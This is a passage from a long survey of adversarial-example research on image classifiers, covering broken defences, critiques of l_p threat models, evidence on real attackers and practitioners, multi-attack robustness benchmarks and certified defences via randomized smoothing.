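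Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no fixed procedure can replace an attack designed by hand, because for any given attack someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Even AutoAttack, an automated package of attacks from the same year, only partly broke two defences that their own attacks broke completely. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test of the attack itself, in which the evaluator modifies the classifier so that an adversarial example is certain to exist within the budget, then checks whether the attack finds it. An attack that does no better than random guessing is too weak to judge the defence, though an attack that passes may still be too weak.

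### Repetitions from 2024 to 2026

SABRE, a defence that filters an attacker's noise out of an image before classification, appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, noticed signs of gradient masking in SABRE's evaluation and found a bug in the code. Correcting one line reduced robust accuracy to 0%. SABRE's designers responded by changing the defence three times, and Carlini broke each new version by altering one more line or, in the last case, by adding a minus sign to a setting of the attack. The robustness originally reported had therefore depended on a programming error that reviewers who read only the paper had little chance of finding.

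Another 2024 defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere" by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, combines predictions from several layers of a network that receives the image at several noisy resolutions. Attacks on it produced patterns that people could recognise as the target class, which was persuasive evidence of robustness at the time. Tramèr and colleagues had counted similar patterns among their reasons for trusting their final figures on asymmetrical adversarial training. In November 2024 Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported that the randomness and the way of combining layers severely masked the gradients. Standard adaptive techniques removed most of the defence's reported 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so recognisable patterns appear to be weaker evidence of robustness than they had seemed.

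Gradient masking is still common, but more evaluators now look for it. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for ballot images, one network kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack that could change every pixel by the full 255 steps. In one case, only the one-step fast gradient sign method reduced accuracy to 0%. The researchers recognised both results as signs of masking and developed a better attack instead of reporting the network as robust.

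*Keep It Real* (2025) reports mixed results for defences that compress and then reconstruct an image to remove the perturbation. One compression model masked gradients and was vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Two models that reconstruct more realistic images lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks. At ε = 16/255, however, an attack with approximate gradients was sometimes more effective than the one with true gradients, which suggests some gradient masking at that perturbation size.

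As of May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break newly proposed defences. It says adversarial training is robust in practice but scales poorly to large models.

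## 2018–2023: The objection that the standard problem does not describe real attackers

The re-tests of published defences mostly checked whether a defence held up under its own rules. In July 2018 Gilmer and colleagues, four researchers at Google Brain and one at Princeton, asked whether those rules described real attackers. They surveyed well over fifty recent papers on defences, and nearly all used the same rules, under which the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data and may change it only within an l_p budget. Many of these papers called small perturbations a serious danger to deployed systems, but Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work that had used the rules to secure a real system. Goodfellow, one of the five, disagreed with part of the argument.

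### Five kinds of freedom

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit.

| Kind of freedom | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed in ways that no person can detect | A stop sign with marks too faint to notice (often proposed, but unconvincing) |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
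| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks like a real input to a person | Someone on a list of banned people disguises their face to pass the cameras while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | A spammer's advertisement, or malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

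Many of these attackers have no original to stay close to. A spammer can write a message from scratch, and how far it is from any message in the filter's test set doesn't matter. Where people do look at the input, their role varies. Viewers of the pirated boxing match want the attacker to succeed, so they will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. The guards want to stop the attacker, but they have never seen the undisguised face, so they can't compare it with the disguise.

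Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product, service or system whose attackers would have to make imperceptible changes, and found no compelling case. Subtle changes are often useful, since they make an attack easier to deny and may delay its discovery. But an attacker who can't manage a subtle change can make a visible one, or start from a different image.

Even if such a case arose, an l_p norm would be a poor way to describe it. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel, like rotating it slightly, is hardly visible but usually puts it far outside the ball. Two altered copies can also be equally far from the original in l_2 distance even though one looks almost untouched and the other badly damaged. Raising ε until the ball includes the shifted photograph would also include the damaged one. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a post on the blog Modern Descartes, compared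 researchers who rely on these norms to someone who searches for a lost key only under the streetlight.

### Knocking over the stop sign

Papers on defences often mention an attacker who alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. In a demonstration by Ivan Evtimov and colleagues, the alterations were easy to see, so even this example does not really follow the standard rules. An attacker who wants cars to crash at a junction has much simpler options, such as knocking the sign over, putting a bag over it or covering it with a picture of another sign, none of which requires knowledge of machine learning. A sign lying on the ground makes the classifier fail from every angle and in any light, which is difficult to achieve with a computed pattern.

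Designers of a self-driving car have to plan for missing signs, such as those blown over by the wind, for signs the detector overlooks, and for pedestrians with road signs printed on their shirts. If the car copes with all of these, resistance to tiny perturbations adds little. A classifier that gained such resistance but misread ordinary signs more often might well make the car less safe.

Gilmer and colleagues treated the other stock examples the same way. A driver might perturb a number plate to avoid speeding tickets, but a person would review a misread plate, and a clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs would defeat the reviewer too. A forger might perturb a cheque so that a machine reads a larger sum, but the bank would reverse the payment once a teller compared it with the cheque. Someone impersonating an employee at a guarded door would do better with a good mask, which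 also fools the guard, than with patterned glasses that fool only the camera. Malware authors do attack classifiers, but they can rewrite their code in any way that keeps it working, and have no reason to limit how many of the defender's features they change.

These arguments concern what a sensible attacker would prefer. Gilmer and colleagues had little data on what attackers actually do, and they called their scenarios sketches.

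### The test set attack

In the simplest attack they describe, the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. They call this the test set attack, because the test set of any imperfect classifier already contains inputs it misclassifies.

If a classifier's ordinary error rate is e and the attacker draws inputs independently, the chance of finding at least one error in n attempts is

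1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

and the average number of attempts needed is 1/e. The CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues show what a defence can do to these numbers. Their ordinary network had an error rate of 4.8%, so an attacker would need about 21 images on average and would have a 39% chance of success within ten. Adversarial training raised the error rate to 12.7%. That lowers the average to about eight images and raises the chance of success within ten to 74%.

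Gilmer and colleagues cited eleven papers whose defences increased ordinary error, and recommended assuming that any such increase makes a system less secure. They also collected pictures that Twitter users had used to fool "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The pictures included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Modern Descartes concluded that the first threat to prepare for is "an army of internet trolls trying all sorts of stupid things".

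The test set attack works only for an attacker who will settle for any error. A troll trying to get an obscene picture past a filter can use any picture the filter misses, but a pirate who wants to stream a particular boxing match can't substitute a different video.

Goodfellow objected to this part of the argument, and the paper gives his view in a separate section. He wrote that for security, the number of errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, whether they carry over to other models and whether they work every time. The images produced by the fast gradient sign method occupy zero volume in the space of all possible images, so counting errors on a random test set would miss them. But an attacker can compute one directly, and it will very probably fool an undefended model.

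He proposed to weigh ordinary errors against errors under attack according to how often attackers turn up. If a fraction q of all inputs are attacks, the overall error rate is

(1 − q) × (error on ordinary inputs) + q × (error on attacked inputs)

In his example, a defence called adversarial logit pairing does better than no defence only if attacks make up at least 7.1% of inputs. That figure came from a ten-step attack, and a stronger attack that caused more errors in the defended model would raise the threshold. For the two CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, the same formula gives a threshold of about 15%, assuming the ordinary network fails on every attacked image.

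Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, derived a similar condition for companies. Suppose all errors cost the same, every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and the robust model errs no more often on attacks than on other inputs. The robust model then pays off only if

z < A × p

where A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p the fraction of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks in 1% of inputs, the loss must stay below 0.95 percentage points. This is generous to the robust model, as no network in the previous sections did as well under attack as without one. It also leaves out the cost of training. On the other hand, a successful attack can cost far more than an ordinary mistake. A borrower who was approved in error may return the money, whereas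 a fraudster may already have moved it to a country that will not cooperate. In such cases a robust model can be worthwhile even if attacks are rare.

Goodfellow returned to the subject in *A Research Agenda* (2019). Most machine-learning methods assume that inputs arrive independently, but an attacker who has found one input that the model gets wrong can submit it repeatedly. Robustness to perturbations does not prevent this. He suggested models that change each time they run, and demonstrated a simple version, which he presented as a direction for research rather than a security measure.

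### Altered backgrounds and random lines

The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was still the most successful defence under the standard rules. Gilmer and colleagues tested it against an attacker who only had to keep the digit recognisable. They counted every pixel within two horizontal or vertical steps of a bright pixel as part of the digit, and let the attacker change all the other pixels by any amount. Under this attack, the network's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

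They also drew a line across each digit at a random position and angle. This required no knowledge of the network or its training data, and the median number of attempts before an error was six.

Neither result surprised them, and training with larger perturbations would not have solved the problem. The altered images were so far from the originals in every l_p norm that a ball big enough to contain them would also have contained genuine images of other digits. A classifier that gave the same answer throughout such a ball would misclassify some of those genuine images.

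Digits on a black background are a crude substitute for the case Gilmer and colleagues had in mind, a filter that must recognise a person in an altered photograph. Still, the experiment changed only what the attacker was allowed to do, with the same dataset and network. The gap between the two threat models was about 89 percentage points, which was all of the robustness that Mądry and colleagues had measured.

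### Is robustness in the norm ball a necessary first step?

A common reply is that robustness to small perturbations is necessary for security, though not sufficient. Let S be the set of all changes that preserve an image's content, and let B be a norm ball small enough to lie inside S. An attacker who can make any change in S can also make any change in B, so robust accuracy over S cannot be higher than robust accuracy over B.

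Robustness in the norm ball is indeed necessary for robustness over S, but accuracy in the ball is only an upper bound on accuracy over S. Raising robust accuracy in the ball from 46% to 70% achieves nothing against the freer attacker if accuracy over S is still zero, as it was for the MNIST digits. Robustness to every other part of S, including shifts, crops and random lines, is just as necessary, so necessity alone is no reason to start with the norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues would start with attackers who apply simple random transformations. Defending against them is also necessary, and evaluators can measure progress without having to find a worst case.

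Robustness in the ball is also unnecessary against some attackers. Someone who can't inspect the model and has only ten attempts may never find a perturbation that causes an error.

Another reply is to give up the claim about security. In March 2019 Catherine Olsson distinguished unsolved research problems from real-world threats in *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*. She wrote that machine-learning experts usually knew the difference, but that journalists and policy people often missed it. A reader answered that many papers also blur it, since they present new kinds of adversarial example without explaining why anyone should study them. In a footnote to the 2018 paper, Goodfellow had already described work on small perturbations as basic research that might later be useful for security.

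Carlini also takes this position. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he discusses an altered picture of a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole. He says that nobody is going to attack anyone this way, but that the example shows how easy it is to make a model perform arbitrarily badly. In earlier slides, *attacks that matter* (Carlini, 2021), he urged researchers to attack real content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers. He also wrote that he did not care whether a defence was robust, only whether "we learn something new".

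On this view, the research can be worthwhile even without a real attacker, but a paper's value has to come from what it explains about neural networks or from methods that work on other problems.

### What attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), some of whom worked at Meta and the security company Norton, had data on attackers. One case study in their paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, used the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. The detector runs several image classifiers on a screenshot of the page and refers uncertain cases to human analysts.

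In July 2022 the detector referred 9,174 pages for review that imitated the forty most targeted websites. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be adversarial examples, then worked out what had confused the detector. The phishers had changed the style of the company's name in 25 pages, blurred the logo in 23, cropped the logo or other parts of the page in 20, and left the name out in 16. Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used such methods, which don't require gradients, for decades to defeat software that reads text in images.

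Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that these attackers very probably did not compute gradients, but acknowledged that only the attackers could confirm this. The sample is also limited to pages that left the detector uncertain. If a gradient attack had made the detector confidently pass a phishing page as harmless, no analyst would have received that page. The study is therefore good evidence that simple attacks are common and partly successful, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent.

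Their account of Facebook's defences against spam shows why an attack on a single classifier may not be enough. One layer of the system looks for automated activity, another for fake or stolen accounts, and another for behaviour that differs from a normal user's. Classifiers that examine the content of a post, the kind researchers usually attack, come last. Spammers generally don't learn which layer blocked them. Many published black-box attacks need hundreds of queries in quick succession, the sort of traffic Facebook's first layer exists to stop.

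A contest in 2021 gives some idea of how much effort an attack takes. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked in a browser, so that seven detectors each gave every page a phishing probability below 0.1. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Research papers often measure effort by the number of queries, and by that measure the team with 320 was the most efficient. But that team consisted of two specialists from the security company Kaspersky, who made their last submission on day 42. The team with 608 queries was one person, who finished on day 12. The team with 9,982 had automated most of its work and probably spent little human effort.

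Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% ran their experiments on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% tested a real system, although one might expect security conferences to pay more attention to real attackers than machine-learning conferences do. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already criticised research for concentrating on isolated vision models and neglecting the systems around them.

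### What practitioners report

Most people who run machine-learning systems have not treated adversarial examples as a priority. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations and asked which attack would hurt them most. Ten chose poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, and six chose model theft. Two chose adversarial examples, and none chose physical ones, such as altered road signs. One security analyst said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" compared with ordinary phishing and malware.

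The sample was small, mostly American and European, and weighted towards security-sensitive fields. The published answers add up to 29, although each organisation had one choice, so small differences between them mean little. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of the subject. The answers show what the organisations worried about, not what attackers were doing to them.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners about actual incidents. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said that someone or something had circumvented one of their AI systems. The researchers could classify only five of these reports as attacks on machine learning. Three of the five were evasion, which means getting a trained model to misjudge an input. In one, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked. The other two were recognition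 errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted were intentional. The recruitment case was therefore the only fairly clear example of evasion, and it did not involve small perturbations. However, nine other replies were empty or too vague to classify, and a company may not notice a successful evasion.

In a larger survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners about who had access to their models and data. In 4.1% of cases, outsiders could both submit inputs and obtain the model itself, as a white-box attack requires. In another 34.6%, they could submit inputs but did not have the model.

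Limits on queries tended to be either very strict or absent. Outsiders could make no queries in 36.5% of cases, fewer than 100 in about 16%, and as many as they liked in another 16%. Only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit between 100 and 1,000, yet eight of the eleven published black-box attacks in the comparison needed that many. Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers are often too generous to the attacker, though all six types of attack they examined, including evasion, were possible against some of the systems. The figures are self-reported and cover only the routes practitioners know about, so the real exposure may be greater.

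These findings complicate the objection of Gilmer and colleagues. The white-box form of the standard problem restricts changes to the input too tightly and, in most cases, assumes the attacker knows too much about the model. A robust accuracy of 45.8% may therefore understate how well a model withstands an attacker who has never seen it, and greatly overstate how well it withstands one who can blur or crop the image. Nobody can say which error is larger without knowing who will attack the system and how.

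Researchers still have good reasons to assume a knowledgeable attacker. Secrecy can fail, and almost half of the practitioners in the 2023 survey fine-tuned models made by third parties, which attackers may also be able to obtain. Apruzzese and colleagues accept the assumption for research, though they think companies are right to deal with more common threats first. Few gradient attacks have been found so far, but perhaps only because easier methods still work. If defenders stopped those, some attackers might turn to harder ones.

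*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) uses new interviews with practitioners, modelled on the work of Siva Kumar and colleagues, to examine whether time, money and ethics influence which security practices companies adopt.

In 2025 Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks, most from a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. They judged that several made little sense for an attacker or could be prevented without robust machine learning. For example, a hat with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from face recognition also makes it obvious to any human observer that the wearer is hiding. They rated evasion as realistic for attackers with partial or minimal knowledge of the model, but impractical for most white-box attackers, who would usually have easier ways to do damage.

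Raff and colleagues found that a robust model is most useful in two situations: when thieves have already stolen the data or the model, and when a company has to give the model to its users. The antivirus product Cylance was an example of the second. Researchers took the program apart, found the list it used to recognise certain harmless software, and copied text associated with that software into malicious files, which the detector then classified as safe. Raff and colleagues considered robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies. But the attack added text to a file, much as spammers add innocent words to a message, and the standard problem's limit on how far each pixel may change would not have covered it.

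## 2019–2023: Models made robust to one kind of change and tested on others

Gilmer and colleagues had argued mostly from scenarios, supported by a small experiment on MNIST. From 2019, other researchers measured the threat-model gap on a larger scale by training networks against one kind of change to an image, then attacking them with kinds not used in training.

### Noise, rotations and training on both

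In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) used the network designs of Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 they trained against three kinds of change: l_infinity noise of up to 4/255 (half the usual limit), l_1 changes totalling at most 2000/255, and rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 test images. In the last two columns, the attacker could use whichever of the two kinds of change worked on a given image.

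| Trained against | l_infinity only | l_infinity or l_1 | l_infinity or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l_infinity | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| l_1 | 53.4% | 53.1% | – |
| Rotation and shift | 0.0% | – | 0.0% |
| Both kinds in the column | – | 61.1% | 65.7% |

The network trained on l_infinity noise lost most of its robustness when the attacker could also rotate the image. Training on rotations gave no robustness to noise. But the network trained on l_1 noise kept 53.4% accuracy under l_infinity noise, which it had not seen in training, so some robustness carried over between norms.

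Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on both kinds of attack by running both on each training image and using the one that caused the higher loss. A single network that matched the specialised networks on each kind would have reached 66.2% and 71.0% in the last two columns. The network trained on both scored about five percentage points lower. Training time also grew with each kind of attack added.

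An attacker who spent part of the budget on a rotation and the rest on noise reduced the last figure in the table further, from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, the same combination reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

Training on several norms worked worst on MNIST, which many researchers considered nearly solved. Networks trained separately against l_1, l_2 or l_infinity attacks resisted those attacks well, but a network trained on all three kept only 52% accuracy against attacks that don't use gradients. Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the network's first layer, which had learned to ignore any pixel dimmer than a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an l_infinity attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't raise them above the threshold. An l_1 or l_2 attacker can make a few pixels much brighter, but the gradient is zero until a pixel passes the threshold, so projected gradient descent doesn't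 brighten it. The network had therefore learned gradient masking from adversarial training, even though the attacks used in training were strong.

### Why robustness to different changes can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that in a simple artificial task, no classifier can resist both l_infinity and l_1 attacks. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals y, and many weak features, each of which is random but has an average slightly on the side of y:

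x₀ = y with probability p₀, otherwise −y
x₁, …, x_d drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1

With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.02, each feature is nearly useless alone, but their sum averages 200 or −200, depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the sum therefore gives the correct label about 98% of the time.

An attacker with an l_infinity budget of 2η, here 0.04, can move every weak feature by 0.04 against the label. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the opposite label, while the strong feature has hardly changed. An attacker with an l_1 budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from −1 to +1, but this uses the whole budget and leaves the weak features unchanged.

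Under the first attack, an input labelled +1 keeps a strong feature that points to +1, but its weak features now point to −1. Under the second attack, the attacker flips the strong feature of an input labelled −1 to +1, while its weak features still point to −1. The two attacked inputs therefore follow the same probability distribution, so any answer the classifier gives is wrong for one of them. The same holds with the labels exchanged. Averaged over the two attacks, the error rate is at least 50%, no better than always answering +1.

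A similar result holds for l_infinity noise and rotations, because a rotation can move the strong feature away from the position the classifier depends on. Real photographs may not behave this way. The l_1 network scored 53.4%, so the conflict on CIFAR-10 is far from total. Tramèr and Boneh offered the theorem as a possible explanation of the trade-offs they measured, not as proof that the trade-offs are unavoidable.

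### Snow, fog and other unforeseen attacks

Training on both noise and rotations requires the defender to know about both in advance. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens when the defender does not know the attack in advance. The researchers trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, each against one of eight attacks, and built a score from six attacks that were neither l_infinity nor l_2. One was an l_1 attack, and the other five warped the image, altered it in the compressed JPEG format, or covered it with fog, snow or a wavy texture. The attacker computed the worst version of each effect, and the optimised snowflakes caused more errors than random ones even though they were fainter.

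For each attack A, the score compares the tested model's accuracy, Acc, with the best accuracy that adversarial training directly against A could achieve, ATA, over six sizes of distortion:

UAR(A) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ)

A score of 100 means the model does as well as one trained against that attack. Testing several attack sizes matters because one l_2-trained network appeared to resist warping until Kang and colleagues made the warps larger.

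The next table gives the results for l_infinity training. The budget is in steps of pixel brightness out of 255.

| Training budget | Accuracy without attack | l_infinity score | Average score on the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

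Up to a training budget of 4, both scores rise, so l_infinity training made the networks more robust in general. Between 4 and 16, the l_infinity score rises another 17 points while the average on the other attacks falls by almost five. A researcher who tested only with l_infinity attacks would have recorded steady progress over that range. These results directly measure benchmark overfitting, although even the network trained with a budget of 32 scored more than twice as high on the other attacks as an undefended one.

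The choice of norm also mattered. Training against l_2 attacks raised the average score on the six attacks to 50.7, well above the best l_infinity result. Training against both l_2 and l_infinity attacks took twice the computation and reached 50.9. Some methods helped without adversarial training. AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of each training image, raised an ordinary network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 with no loss of accuracy on unattacked images.

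In 2023 Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues published a much expanded version of the paper under the same title, with eighteen new attacks. Their benchmark uses eight attacks on the full ImageNet dataset and reports average accuracy instead of a ratio. They used human volunteers to check that the attacks don't change what the pictures show.

An ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image network, averaged 1.6% accuracy across eight attacks other than the l_infinity attack. Training it against l_infinity attacks raised this average to 10.0%, and training it against l_2 attacks raised it to 13.9%. ConvNeXt-V2, a large modern network with no adversarial training, averaged 19.2%, even though its accuracy under l_infinity attack, the usual measure of robustness, was 0.0%.

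The comparison does not separate the effect of training from the effects of network size and design. Two modern networks trained against l_infinity attacks kept 22.3% and 25.8%, so adversarial training may still help when the network is already good. The best result, 27.7%, came from DINOv2, another large network without adversarial training. Kaufmann and colleagues concluded that general progress in computer vision had at least partly carried over to unforeseen attacks, but not to l_p attacks.

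The averages also hide large differences between attacks. ConvNeXt-V2 kept 39.1% accuracy under warping but 0.0% under the JPEG attack, while a smaller ConvNeXt trained against l_infinity attacks kept 23.8% under warping and 39.0% under JPEG. An attacker who can choose would use the attack that each network handles worst, and an average over eight attacks doesn't measure accuracy in that case.

### The worst of 180 attacks

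*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) reported both the average and the worst case. It tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of change, including l_p noise, colour shifts and small movements of pixels, at 20 strengths each. It scored each attack much as Kang and colleagues had, using a small network trained against exactly that attack as the reference.

The best average score was 67.76, for a model trained on l_1, l_2 and l_infinity attacks with additional data. A model trained against l_2 attacks alone, with the help of a million synthetic images, came second with 65.44. So on average, training against one norm carried over rather well to colour shifts and the other attacks in the set.

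The worst-case scores, meaning each model's lowest score among the 180 attacks, were much lower, and the best model reached 3.30. The reference network's accuracy can't exceed 100%, so this model classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under its worst attack, while random guessing among ten classes would give 10%. An attacker who could choose a different attack for each image would do at least as well. These scores may be a little too high, because Dai and colleagues used only part of the standard l_p attack package to save time.

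The attacks that moved pixels were the hardest to defend against. The highest average score against elastic warping was 38.48, from a model trained only against l_infinity noise. This was another case in which l_p training helped against a different kind of attack.

Methods that raise robustness to a single known attack did not reliably help here. Among networks trained against attacks limited by a learned measure of visual similarity, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. The average score alone would have made longer training and extra data look like progress. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, and a million extra synthetic images raised the average considerably but barely changed the worst case.

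Worst-case accuracy is a severe test, and it depends on which attacks are in the set, since adding another type can lower it but never raise it. But average accuracy also depends on the set, and it corresponds to an attacker who picks attacks at random.

### Images that deserve a new label

These studies found networks that were too sensitive to changes outside the norm ball, but a network can also be too insensitive to changes inside it. Calculating robust accuracy requires assuming that every image in the ball keeps its original label, which is false when the perturbation budget is large enough.

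In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied what they called invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the attacker changes an image so that people give it a different label but the classifier keeps its old answer. In the more familiar kind of adversarial example, the classifier's answer changes although the correct label hasn't.

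One of their examples is a classifier that sets every pixel brighter than 0.5 to white and every other pixel to black before it classifies a digit. MNIST pixels are mostly close to 0 or 1, so noise of up to 0.4 per pixel rarely has any effect, and the classifier is very robust by the l_infinity measure. An attacker could take a 4 with an open top and close it with grey strokes of brightness 0.4. A person may well read the result as a 9, but the classifier turns the grey strokes black and outputs 4, which the standard test counts as correct.

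Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment on real defences in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, their program searched the training set for digits of other classes, rotated and shifted them slightly, and found the one closest to the original. It then moved the original towards that digit as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

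With a budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of the digits and the hand-made changes on 26%. With a budget of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and the hand-made changes on 88%. The attacks were designed only to change what people read, so they didn't take any classifier into account.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a certified classifier on the images altered by up to 0.4 per pixel. Its designers had proved that it classifies 87% of MNIST test images correctly and that no change within that limit alters those answers. On the 100 images made by the program, it gave the original label 96% of the time, which the standard test would count as 96% robust accuracy, but it agreed with the people who had looked at the images only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made images, it agreed with them 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

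The proof was correct. It guaranteed that the answer would stay the same, and for many of these images the answer should have changed.

Goodfellow had argued in 2018 that l_infinity budgets on MNIST were safe because the closest digits from different classes were 0.76 apart. But an image halfway between those two digits is 0.38 from each, so a classifier robust on both digits at a budget of 0.4 would have to give it both labels. The comparison also covered only images in the dataset, whereas an attacker can draw new digits. These problems undermine the practice of copying labels from nearby images at a budget of 0.4 and, to a smaller extent, at 0.3.

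A smaller budget only partly removes the problem. On images that people had relabelled, networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often, and even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. With changes of up to 0.4, the undefended network agreed with people on 51% of the relabelled images, compared with 16% for a network trained by projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.3, whose threat model does not cover changes that large. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training reduced the harm, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

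The underlying difficulty, which Gilmer and colleagues had raised, is that no simple norm matches human judgement. For example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet photograph and adding faint random noise to another can be changes of the same l_2 size. A classifier that ignores every change of that size will miss the pineapple, and one that doesn't may misclassify the noisy image. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance that always ranks such pairs correctly is as hard as solving the classification task. Anyone who had such a distance could classify a new image perfectly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled example.

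Over-robust networks can still get high test accuracy because MNIST is so tidy. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, even under noise of 0.4, but it would presumably be a poor sign in other handwriting. This difference between MNIST and other handwriting helped to hide the threat-model gap.

The human study covered only MNIST, because no other image dataset had networks robust to such large changes. It shows that raising the budget is not a safe way to make the standard problem more realistic, but it is not evidence that most labels become wrong at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, which is much smaller.

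### What a certificate covers

Researchers developed certified defences because defences tested only against particular attacks had repeatedly failed. Randomized smoothing scaled best to large images, and later work used the form of it presented in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

The method takes any classifier f and adds random noise to the image before each classification. The smoothed classifier g gives the label that f returns most often:

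g(x) = the label c for which f(x + noise) = c is most probable

The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. If the attacker moves the image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds largely overlap. A label that won by a wide margin in the old cloud must therefore still win in the new one. If f returns the top label with probability of at least p, where p is above one half, the smoothed classifier's answer can't change for any perturbation with an l_2 size below

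R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, R is about 1.16. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator classifies thousands of noisy copies and uses a statistical lower estimate, which has a small chance of error that the evaluator can set in advance.

The weak point was the classifier f, since ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images. Earlier researchers had trained special classifiers or noise removers. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) instead combined two existing models without further training. The first was a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise and is therefore good at cleaning up noisy photographs. The second was an ordinary high-accuracy classifier.

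On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the combination had a certified accuracy of 71.1% for perturbations with an l_2 size of up to 0.5, compared with 57.0% for the best earlier result. The advantage disappeared for larger perturbations, and at an l_2 size of 3.0 the combination certified 13.1% of images, while several earlier methods had reached 20% or more. Carlini and colleagues wrote that their method required no new technical ideas. The improvement came from better image generators and classifiers, which other researchers had built for other purposes.

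A certificate of this kind closes the attack-strength gap because no attack within the stated budget, including any invented later, can push accuracy on those 1,000 photographs below 71.1%. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong through statistical error.

The threat-model gap remains, and it may be wide. An ImageNet photograph in this experiment has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. An attacker who spreads an l_2 budget of 0.5 evenly over them can change each by 0.0013, about a third of one brightness step out of 255. The attacker could instead use the whole budget to change a single colour value by half its range. The certificate does not cover shifted photographs or ones with a logo pasted in a corner.

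### The proposal to widen the problem

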